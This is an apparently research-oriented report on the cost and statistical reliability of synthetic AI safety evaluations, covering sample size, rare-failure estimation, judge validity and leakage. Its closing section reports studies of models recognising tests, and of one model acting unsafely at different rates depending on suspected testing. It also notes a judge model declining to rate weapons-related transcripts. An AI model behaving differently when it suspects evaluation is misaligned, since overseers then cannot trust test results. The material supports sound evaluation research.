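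In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) estimated how caching affects the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs. In a simulation of near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and charging full price for all input overstated the cost by a factor of about 7.1. That factor fell to 4.0 when caching was 90% efficient and 2.4 at 75%, so a budget that assumes perfect caching could be far too low.

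Even with caching, cost rose faster than the number of turns. Kumar and Pandey estimated an exponent of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool's output explained 4%. Part of the relationship between turns and cost is automatic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The data also left out runs that hit their turn limit. Still, a developer who wants a cheaper agent test should probably consider lowering the turn limit before shortening the tools' output.

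The discount for cached input disappears if the start of the prompt keeps changing. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that up to 99% of input came from the cache in some applications, but 1% or less in those that rearranged their context at every turn. A cap on prompt length can therefore raise the total cost. Suppose the software keeps each prompt to 4,000 tokens by dropping the oldest text at every turn, and so loses the cache. Over 50 turns, this costs as much as 200,000 full-price tokens, while sending the whole history with caching costs as much as 86,250. At these prices, the cap only becomes cheaper after about 140 turns.

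### How coverage multiplies the number of items

Longer rollouts make each item more expensive, and broader coverage requires more items. Suppose the developer of the laboratory test wants to vary six attributes of each question: the instrument, the procedure, the type of error, the material, the evidence available and the user's experience. If each attribute has five possible values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing one question per combination, with 20 attempts at each, takes 312,500 rollouts. A seventh attribute with five values would multiply that number by five.

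Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes a control system with 20 sensors, each with ten possible values. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations would take billions of years. Ten tests can include every value of every sensor once, but would probably miss faults that appear only when particular values occur together.

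Pairwise testing is a compromise that includes every pair of values at least once but leaves out most larger combinations. The laboratory test has 15 pairs of attributes and 25 pairs of values for each, or 375 pairs of values in total. Each item contains 15 of these, so the developer needs at least 25 items.

Twenty-five items are enough, and *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) describes how to construct them. The values of each attribute are numbered from 0 to 4. The first two attributes, a and b, run through all 25 of their combinations. The other four are the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b are divided by 5. For a = 2 and b = 3, the item is (2, 3, 0, 3, 1, 4). The values of any two attributes determine a and b, so every pair of values occurs in exactly one item.

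At 20 attempts each, the test now takes 500 rollouts instead of 312,500. It may need a few more items, because some combinations make no sense, such as a procedure paired with an instrument it doesn't use.

The saving comes from leaving out larger combinations. The 25 items contain only a fifth of the possible triples of values, so the test can easily miss a failure that requires a particular combination of instrument, material and error type. Colbourn gives vᵗ as a lower bound on the number of items needed to cover every combination of t attributes with v values each. With five values per attribute, covering all triples takes at least 125 items, and all groups of four at least 625.

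How many attributes to cover in combination depends on how many a typical failure involves. In conventional software, most failures come from one or two factors and progressively fewer from three or more, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. NIST says covering pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. For the laboratory test, covering combinations of six would mean running all 15,625 cases.

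AI models may not follow the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026) says that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve few factors. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides a way to check that assumption by running every combination. It gave four models 1,500 questions about images, then degraded both the image and the wording of each question. The image and the wording each had five kinds of change, at four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question.

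In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct answer, "Black", when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". Among the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the tests of combined changes failed, so most of the problem would not have shown in an average score.

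Wan and Wang then found that a pairwise set of 25 combinations would have caught 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other, compared with about 43% for 25 combinations chosen at random. Trying the strongest changes first would have caught 65% and 68%. These were small models answering questions about pictures, so the figures may not carry over to preparedness tests. They do show that a model can pass a test containing every pair of values and still fail on combinations that the test left out.

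Testing in an order based on other models' failures found about 80% with the same 25 combinations. Collecting those earlier results from scratch would have taken 327,000 to 420,000 calls, compared with about 10,000 to 13,000 to test a new model on 300 questions. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who has already done full runs on earlier models.

### Money and waiting time

The number of calls largely determines the bill, but the time a developer waits also depends on how many calls can run at once. Rollouts don't depend on each other, so Bloom runs its scenarios in parallel, as Anthropic explains. The turns within a rollout must run in order because each reply depends on the last.

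If each of the 268,800 calls in Bloom's benchmark takes ten seconds, the benchmark would take 31 days with one call running at a time, about three days with ten, and seven and a half hours with 100. The bill is the same in all three cases. However many calls run at once, the benchmark takes at least five minutes, because a 15-turn sabotage rollout needs 31 calls in sequence.

Doubling the number of items doubles the cost but need not lengthen the run if there is spare capacity. Using twice as many turns per item increases both the cost and the running time. Providers limit how fast a customer can send requests. Petri Bloom allows ten connections to a model by default, and Meridian Labs warns that raising this limit can slow a run if the provider rejects requests and the software has to keep retrying.

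Some methods save money but take longer. An adaptive test uses the answers so far to choose the next item, and can often stop early. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on cheaper testing, found that adaptive methods add waiting time because their rounds have to run in sequence, while a subset fixed in advance can run in parallel. For example, 1,000 single-call questions run 100 at a time take ten rounds. An adaptive test that needs only 200 questions makes a fifth of the calls, but takes 200 rounds if it chooses them one by one. Choosing them in batches of 20 would reduce this to ten rounds, but each choice would then be based on less up-to-date results.

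## Statistical theory: what extra test items buy

Each extra item adds about as much to the bill as the one before, but it adds less precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The target model has a true pass rate over that whole population, and its score on the test differs from the true rate by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If evaluators score each item as a pass or a fail, it is:

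standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the pass rate and N is the number of independent items. At a pass rate of 0.5, 100 items give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 items give 2.5. Because N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true pass rate.

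In the laboratory test discussed earlier, the model got 34 out of 50 answers correct, against an indicative threshold of 35. Its score is 68% with a standard error of 6.6 points, so the interval runs from 55% to 81%, and the 70% threshold lies well inside it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that an interval that crosses a threshold leaves the decision unresolved.

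If the developer adds 450 questions and the score stays at 68%, the interval narrows to between 64% and 72%, which still includes the threshold. Excluding it would take about 2,090 questions, more than 40 times as many as in the original test. If the model had instead scored 50% on the first 50 questions, the interval would have run from 36% to 64%, which excludes the threshold. The number of questions a developer needs therefore depends mostly on how close the model is to the threshold, and halving that distance quadruples the number.

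An adaptive test could stop as soon as the interval clears the threshold, but Ling and colleagues note that this is reliable only if the stopping rule is designed for repeated checking.

### Small test sets

The interval above relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can fail badly on small test sets. If a model passes all 20 questions, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 passes can't show that the model never fails.

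Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests with known pass rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that assumes every pass rate is equally likely before testing. For 20 passes out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%.

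They disagree with Miller only on a narrow point, since they accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of items. But a large synthetic set can still have the same problem if developers report results by category. A set of 2,000 questions spread evenly over 100 categories has only 20 in each.

### Comparing two models on the same items

A developer may also want to know whether a new model scores higher than an older one. If both models answer the same items, the developer can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, which cancels much of the variation in item difficulty.

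Variance, the square of the standard error, is useful here because independent sources of error add up. Let V be the variance of each model's scores across items and r the correlation between the two models' scores. Then:

variance of the difference = 2V(1 − r) / N

If each model answers different questions, r is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, so the developer needs half as many items for the same precision.

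Miller gives an example in which a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The models' chances of passing an item range evenly from 0 to 1, so V = 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, using 1/9 as the variance of the difference per item. However, the stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. Without pairing, each model would need about 1,450.

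The example assumes that the developer knows each model's exact chance of answering each question correctly. If each model instead answers each question once, luck adds another 1/6 to each model's variance. The number of questions needed rises to about 3,630 with pairing and 4,360 without. Pairing now reduces the number by only 17%, because it removes the variance from differences in question difficulty but not the variance from luck in individual answers.

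### New items or repeated attempts

Repeating each item reduces that luck. With K attempts at each of N items, the variance of one model's score is:

variance = B / N + W / (NK)

B is the variance between items, meaning how much the model's chance of passing differs from one item to the next. W is the variance within items, meaning how much its results vary when it attempts the same item again. Repeats reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, which gives the following standard errors:

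| Items | Attempts per item | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

For a fixed number of rollouts, one attempt per item gives the smallest variance under this formula if new items are free and independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing the same number of calls on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and varied the prompt wording once the questions ran out.

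Repeats become worthwhile when items are expensive to make. If writing an item costs w and each attempt costs c, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives:

best number of attempts = √((w / c) × (W / B))

Suppose a synthetic item takes four calls to write and each attempt takes two. If W is twice as large as B, two attempts per item are best. If the developer reuses the set for 16 models, writing an item takes only a quarter of a call per model, and one attempt is best. For an expert-written item that costs as much as 400 calls and is used for one model, 20 attempts are best.

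Pairing results and averaging over repeated attempts also help when the set of items is fixed. HumanEval, a test of programming skill, has only 164 problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang calculated that two typical models must differ by 11 points on it for the difference to be statistically significant, if each model attempts each problem once and the developer ignores the pairing. Either pairing the results or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The two methods work well together because pairing removes much of the variance between items, and averaging reduces the variance within items, which is most of what remains. Wang found this pattern on many tests of correctness, but did not study tests of behaviour such as flattery or sabotage.

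Repeated attempts also show how consistent a model is. Cheng and colleagues tested how well 1,100 runs could predict the result of running 880 coding tasks five times each, or 4,400 runs in total. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the paired runs rarely disagreed, the remaining runs would probably agree with the first ones too, which justified a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs chosen at random from all 4,400, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals apply to the average over those 880 tasks and do not include uncertainty about the model's performance on other tasks.

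Some errors do not shrink with more items or more attempts. Messing analysed 141 prompts and responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judge models. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of their instructions accounted for another 12.4%. Adding items reduces neither part, so even an unlimited number would have cut the standard error by only about a quarter. Moving from one judge and one wording of the instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

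### Why related items count for less

All the formulas so far assume independent items. Synthetic sets often break this assumption, because a model that can solve one version of a template, scenario or seed question can probably solve the others.

The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For N items in groups of m, it is:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

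The correlation ρ measures how similar the results are within a group. At ρ = 0, every item counts in full. At ρ = 1, all the items in a group give the same result, so the group counts as one item. The table shows what happens at ρ = 0.5:

| Items | Seeds | Items per seed | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

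The 1,000 items made from 100 seeds carry about as much information as 182 independent items. At a pass rate of 0.5, the standard error is 3.7 points, but a developer who treated the items as independent would report 1.6. Writing another 9,000 versions of the same seeds raises the effective sample size by only 16, and it cannot exceed 200 however many versions are added. Doubling the number of seeds while keeping the total at 1,000 items raises the effective sample size to 333 with no extra rollouts.

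In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this theory on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 points when each set used 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each used ten versions of each of ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored this grouping contained the true score only about half the time.

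The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. The simple formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would make scores 2.8 times as variable, but the measured figure was 3.5. It underestimated the difference because the broader sets used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. A version of the formula that accounted for this predicted the result almost exactly.

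Items from the same source can be less similar than this. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation within projects of only about 0.04. A sample of 40 tasks from two projects was statistically equivalent to about 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. A developer therefore needs to measure ρ for each kind of test, which requires recording the seed of each item.

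Miller recommends correcting the standard error afterwards by calculating it from the groups. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions gave roughly the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. The method becomes unreliable when there are few groups. For Qiu's sets with ten templates, 95% intervals from a similar method contained the true score only 85% of the time.

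Estimating ρ in advance from other templates worked better, bringing the figure to about 93%, but the pilot test took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. This approach is practical only if the developer uses the estimate for many evaluations or can take it from earlier results.

Items can also be correlated across the whole set, because the same generator wrote them all. If each pair of items had a correlation of just 0.001, a set of 1,000 would be worth 500 independent items, a set of 10,000 would be worth 909, and no set, however large, would be worth 1,000. At a correlation of 0.002, the limit would be 500. Such small correlations are very hard to measure from a pilot of a few hundred items, so a developer may not discover the limit until after paying for a large set.

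### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a model has a chance p of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it completes N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / N

Observing no failures in 100 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If each trial is a five-turn conversation that uses 11 calls, the test requires about 330,000 calls, more than the estimated total for Bloom's published benchmark.

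A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the developer would need around 47,000 trials with no more than one failure. If the judge model notices only 80% of failures, the developer would need 37,500 trials with no detected failures. Repeating the same few prompts thousands of times does not meet the requirement, because the formula assumes that trials are independent draws from the range of possible prompts.

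*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models made no errors in a million trials on certain mathematics templates. The resulting upper bound was 5.3 failures per million, rather than the 3 per million given by the formula, because the paper used a stricter 99% interval. Few developers could afford a million trials of a long agent task.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

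Evaluators can run fewer trials if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A prompt that produces only safe replies in a small test may still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the highest of these probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger set.

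Their method assumes that −log p, where p is the highest chance of failure among n prompts, shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest chances they observe.

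They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A developer can still use a forecast that is off by a factor of ten to spot a problem, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

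The method also depends on the worst prompts following the assumed pattern. Chance can greatly affect a forecast based on ten data points, and a type of prompt that appears once in 50,000 may not resemble anything in the smaller set. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

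Savings depend on how a developer measures each prompt's chance of causing a failure. If the dangerous output is one specific sentence, the developer can calculate that chance from the model's word probabilities in a single pass. For free-form answers, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt. A test with 1,000 prompts would then require at least 100,000 replies, more than three times the 30,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. However, the larger test forecasts the failure rate of the worst prompt, not the average rate.

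### Sampling where failures are likely

Kim and colleagues instead looked for failures where they were most common. They used mathematics templates with about 100,000 versions each and found that errors often depended on one detail. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7.

The method starts by drawing versions of a template at random. After each round, it raises the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failures, so later rounds contain more of them. After ten rounds, it corrects for this bias by giving each failure a weight:

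weight = chance of drawing the version at random / chance of drawing it with the new method

If the new method draws a version ten times as often as random sampling would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, as long as the method can draw every version that can cause a failure. Kim and colleagues guarantee this by mixing in some ordinary random sampling.

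In the best case, this method reached the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer trials. That case was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where most of its errors involved a single number. On another template, where the same model failed more often and its failures were more spread out, the method saved almost no trials. Most of the other savings were more than twofold but far below 156-fold.

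These figures describe persistent errors, because a trial counted as a failure only if a majority vote over several answers was wrong. The best case used 16 answers per trial, and with four the saving on the same template was only about 6%. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective without majority voting, since one-off failures are less predictable. This matters for preparedness tests, where a single dangerous reply may be enough to cause harm.

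Targeted sampling can also produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong if it misses a type of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests on programming tasks in which weighted estimates were badly wrong when the sampled failures included few of the types that occurred in ordinary use. Some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because a rare failure appeared once and received an enormous weight.

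Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of learning a new way to draw samples. They pause generation at intervals and shift more of the budget to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure. They identify these replies from the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often cannot see.

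### Situations the generator never produces

Every formula in this section describes the population from which the items come. For a synthetic set, that population is everything the generator would produce if it ran forever with the same instructions. A standard error of 1 point means that another set from the same generator would probably give a similar score. It does not measure how much the score would differ on a set from another generator or in real use.

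Statistically, all the items from one generator form a single group. Qiu notes that no analysis of a sample from one source can show how much results vary between sources. A developer could learn something about this variation by having several generators write tests of the same skill and comparing the scores, but the generators may share blind spots.

The gap matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model completes 30,000 generated conversations without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind the generator never writes, and the model fails in half of those, its failure rate in real use would be at least 1 in 200, or 50 times the bound. Running another 300,000 conversations from the same generator would not reveal these failures.

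## Experiments that check synthetic tests against known answers

Nobody knows how often a model encourages delusions across all its conversations, so researchers can't check a test of that behaviour against the true rate. They check it indirectly, by giving a model the behaviour on purpose and seeing whether the test detects it, or by comparing the test's results with human judgments and older tests.

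### Planted quirks

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known quirks. They wrote instructions that gave a Claude model ten quirks, one at a time, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects. Bloom ran 50 rollouts on each quirky model and 50 on the same model without the instructions. The researchers hid these instructions from the models that ran and scored the conversations. They ran each set of 50 rollouts three times with example transcripts and three times without, for a total of 6,000 rollouts.

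Bloom clearly separated the quirky model from its baseline for nine of the ten quirks, even without examples. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline already promoted itself about as often as the model instructed to do so.

With 50 independent rollouts per model, two elicitation rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling three suites lowers this to about 11 points. The experiment therefore shows that Bloom can detect a strong quirk, but not that it could detect a rise from 2% to 4% in a dangerous behaviour. A model explicitly told to flatter people is also probably easier to detect than one that learned to do so in training. Distinguishing two models doesn't show that either measured rate is accurate.

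### Human checks of the judge

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

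With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. That is good evidence that the judge broadly agrees with people, but three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show much about its accuracy on any one behaviour. A rank correlation can also miss a constant error. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, the order would barely change, but transcripts that deserved a 5 or 6 would count towards the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus agreed with people most often at the extremes, and the few serious disagreements showed no pattern.

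Human labels can be wrong too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three judges on ten transcripts each without seeing their verdicts. One judge agreed with the person on only seven. The paper attributes the disagreement to the person, who overlooked file edits that seemed unimportant, although the scoring guide counted any edit. If the ten transcripts had been a random sample, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. But the sample deliberately included borderline cases, and the paper presents the check only as a way to catch large errors.

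Some judges refuse to score certain transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, and most of those 126 were about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined only nine. A preparedness test could lose many of its most relevant results this way.

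### Changing the models that run the test

The choice of models that write and act out the scenarios can change the scores, as the earlier experiments with Bloom showed, but rankings may be more stable. In the system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to run three suites of 50 rollouts on each model and got the same order. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the check was not fully independent, because Bloom's example transcripts copied the format of the original test.

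The researchers then varied the settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the model running the test could do. With four models, 0.38 is not clearly better than chance. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting while the other three changed order, so the evidence that it is the least biased is much stronger than the evidence for the full ranking.

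*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes a similar check, which measured how often a small Qwen model encouraged self-harm when the researchers steered its output towards that behaviour. The rate was 99.5% when Gemma 4 wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and 89.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both. The paper calls the rate stable, which is fair for such a common behaviour, but a 10-point gap could decide whether a model reaches an indicative threshold.

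The choice of model to simulate users causes similar differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. An auditor model may also refuse to run part of a test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) left two comparisons out of its main analysis because a GPT-5.6 auditor refused unless the scenario included a real codebase.

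### Agreement with human-written tests

Human approval was the main early check on synthetic tests. In 2022, crowdworkers checking Perez and colleagues' datasets sometimes agreed with the model-written labels more than with the labels in comparable human-written datasets. But people can approve of questions that are too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that people often rated model-written versions of reading tests as more valid than the originals, even though they were easier for models.

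A closer check is to give the same models both kinds of test. Sordo and colleagues report that models scored higher on STELLAR-E's best synthetic sets than on the human-made benchmark, by an average of 5.7% of the ten-point scale. The average covers two models in two languages, with individual gaps from 0.7% to 10.9%. The smallest gap was for Llama 2 in Italian, where the total scores nearly matched even though the model scored lower for accuracy on the synthetic set and lower for relevance on the human-made one. In English, the strong model outscored the weak one by 2.48 points on the human-made benchmark but by only 1.96 on the synthetic set.

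A developer who only wants to rank models may not mind if every score is too high. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write questions from the passages behind 12 existing question sets. With questions from a group of five generators, the rank correlation between synthetic and human-written tests was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones. The multiple-choice correlation was 0.92 with questions from Llama 4 Maverick alone, but 0.25 with questions from the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%.

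Agreement can also be weak within a single subject. *YourBench* (2025) describes synthetic copies of seven MMLU subjects. Average scores across the subjects ranked the models in the same order as the originals, but the correlation between synthetic and original scores on individual subjects was only about 0.3. That is a problem for preparedness tests, which usually concern one narrow subject. The synthetic questions were also harder than the originals, so a developer can't assume that synthetic tests are always too easy and correct for this by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

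van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search a set of documents before answering. Synthetic and human questions mostly agreed on the best search settings. They often disagreed, and sometimes gave opposite rankings, when the researchers compared five language models. One likely reason is that the synthetic questions were specific while real users' questions were often vague. Each set had only about 100 questions, so some of the disagreement could be chance.

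*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, used 62,899 model-written documents to test software that sorts texts by subject. Its rankings of 24 embedding models correlated at 0.87 with rankings on passages from human-written books and at 0.77 with rankings on library records. The scores did not transfer, however. A simple classifier trained on the synthetic documents scored 0.88 out of 1 on other synthetic documents but 0.32 on the book passages. Factors other than synthetic text also contributed to the drop, since a classifier trained on the book passages scored only 0.21 on the library records.

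Safety tests give a more mixed picture. Rashid and colleagues tested four models with human-written questions, generic synthetic questions and questions from NodeSyn's full taxonomy. The table shows how often each model gave medical advice without a warning:

| Model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
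| D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

Models B and D were the worst on the human-written questions but tied for best on the generic synthetic ones. NodeSyn also ranked B last, but it ranked C, the safest model on the human-written questions, second worst. On questions about self-harm, NodeSyn and the human-written questions ranked all four models in the same order. A developer can't tell in advance how closely a synthetic test's ranking will match that of a human-written one, so a synthetic test of a new subject needs at least a small human-written test for comparison.

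### Wrong answers in the key

Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions generated from textbooks and found that 111 had sound wording and a correct answer, an error rate of 7.5% (95% interval about 4% to 14%). In one faulty item, the stored answer was chromium oxide, but the source passage mentioned only "an oxide layer" on stainless steel.

If a model's correct answers to such questions count as failures, its score is:

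measured score = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong keys)

If 7.5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74% and misses an indicative threshold of 75%. The error lowers every model's score by the same proportion, except for models that share the generator's mistakes and get credit for them. It therefore affects rankings less than thresholds.

One reply to this objection is that human labels are imperfect too. Bommarito cites a study of 465,187 works in which different library cataloguers assigned identical sets of subject headings only 39.4% of the time. A developer can also have experts check a random sample of the answer key, which costs much less than having them write the whole test.

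### Tests that favour their authors

A generator may write questions that suit models like itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write translation tests and score the results. Each model ranked itself first, even when the other models' tests agreed on a different order. The test material and the judging both contributed to this advantage, and their combined effect was larger than either alone. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on their own tests, with an average bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another (zero means no advantage).

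Using more varied source texts reduced the bias in Xu and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it. Developers can also keep one model from dominating by dividing the writing among models from several companies, though these models may still share blind spots. Part of Bommarito's collection does this with 15 models, none of which wrote more than about 9% of the documents.

If a company's own model writes a preparedness test of dangerous capability, self-bias could make the new model score too high. The result could at least be too much caution rather than too little, since the company may adopt safeguards it didn't need. In a test of harmful behaviour, the same familiarity could make a model look safer than it is.

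### Scenarios that are too alike

Synthetic scenarios can be repetitive even when each one is well written. Majurski and Matuszek found that GPT-4.1 wrote clear and accurate questions, but they were less varied than those from some weaker models. Simulated users are also too alike. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. An agent that does well with them may struggle with people who are vague or impatient.

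Developers can ask for more variety. When Gupta and colleagues raised Bloom's diversity setting, a model that could not see the setting rated the suites as more diverse. This only shows that the scenarios differed from each other, and a suite could be rated as diverse but contain no impatient users.

### Leakage into training data

If a test becomes public, later models may train on its questions and answers. A developer can reduce this risk by generating new synthetic items after a model's training data ends. Bommarito's system can do this while keeping the same labels and task design, but he argues that this is a weaker defence than it looks, because new documents rule out direct copying but still carry the generator's biases.

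Training on reworded copies of a test is also hard to detect. Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for word sequences that also appear in the test, and Bommarito cites research showing that this search misses reworded copies. He also cites a new mathematics test, built to match an older one, on which some models scored up to eight points lower. A developer who suspects a leak can likewise compare a model's scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. Changing only the names and numbers in a template is probably not enough to make an item new, because the model may have learned the template.

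A model can also learn about testing in general without seeing the questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that this knowledge may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention a test.

### Evaluation awareness

Several 2026 papers measured how well models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models whether each one came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

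These figures measure how often models recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. *SayDo* (2026) measured unprompted suspicion in tests of models controlling simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

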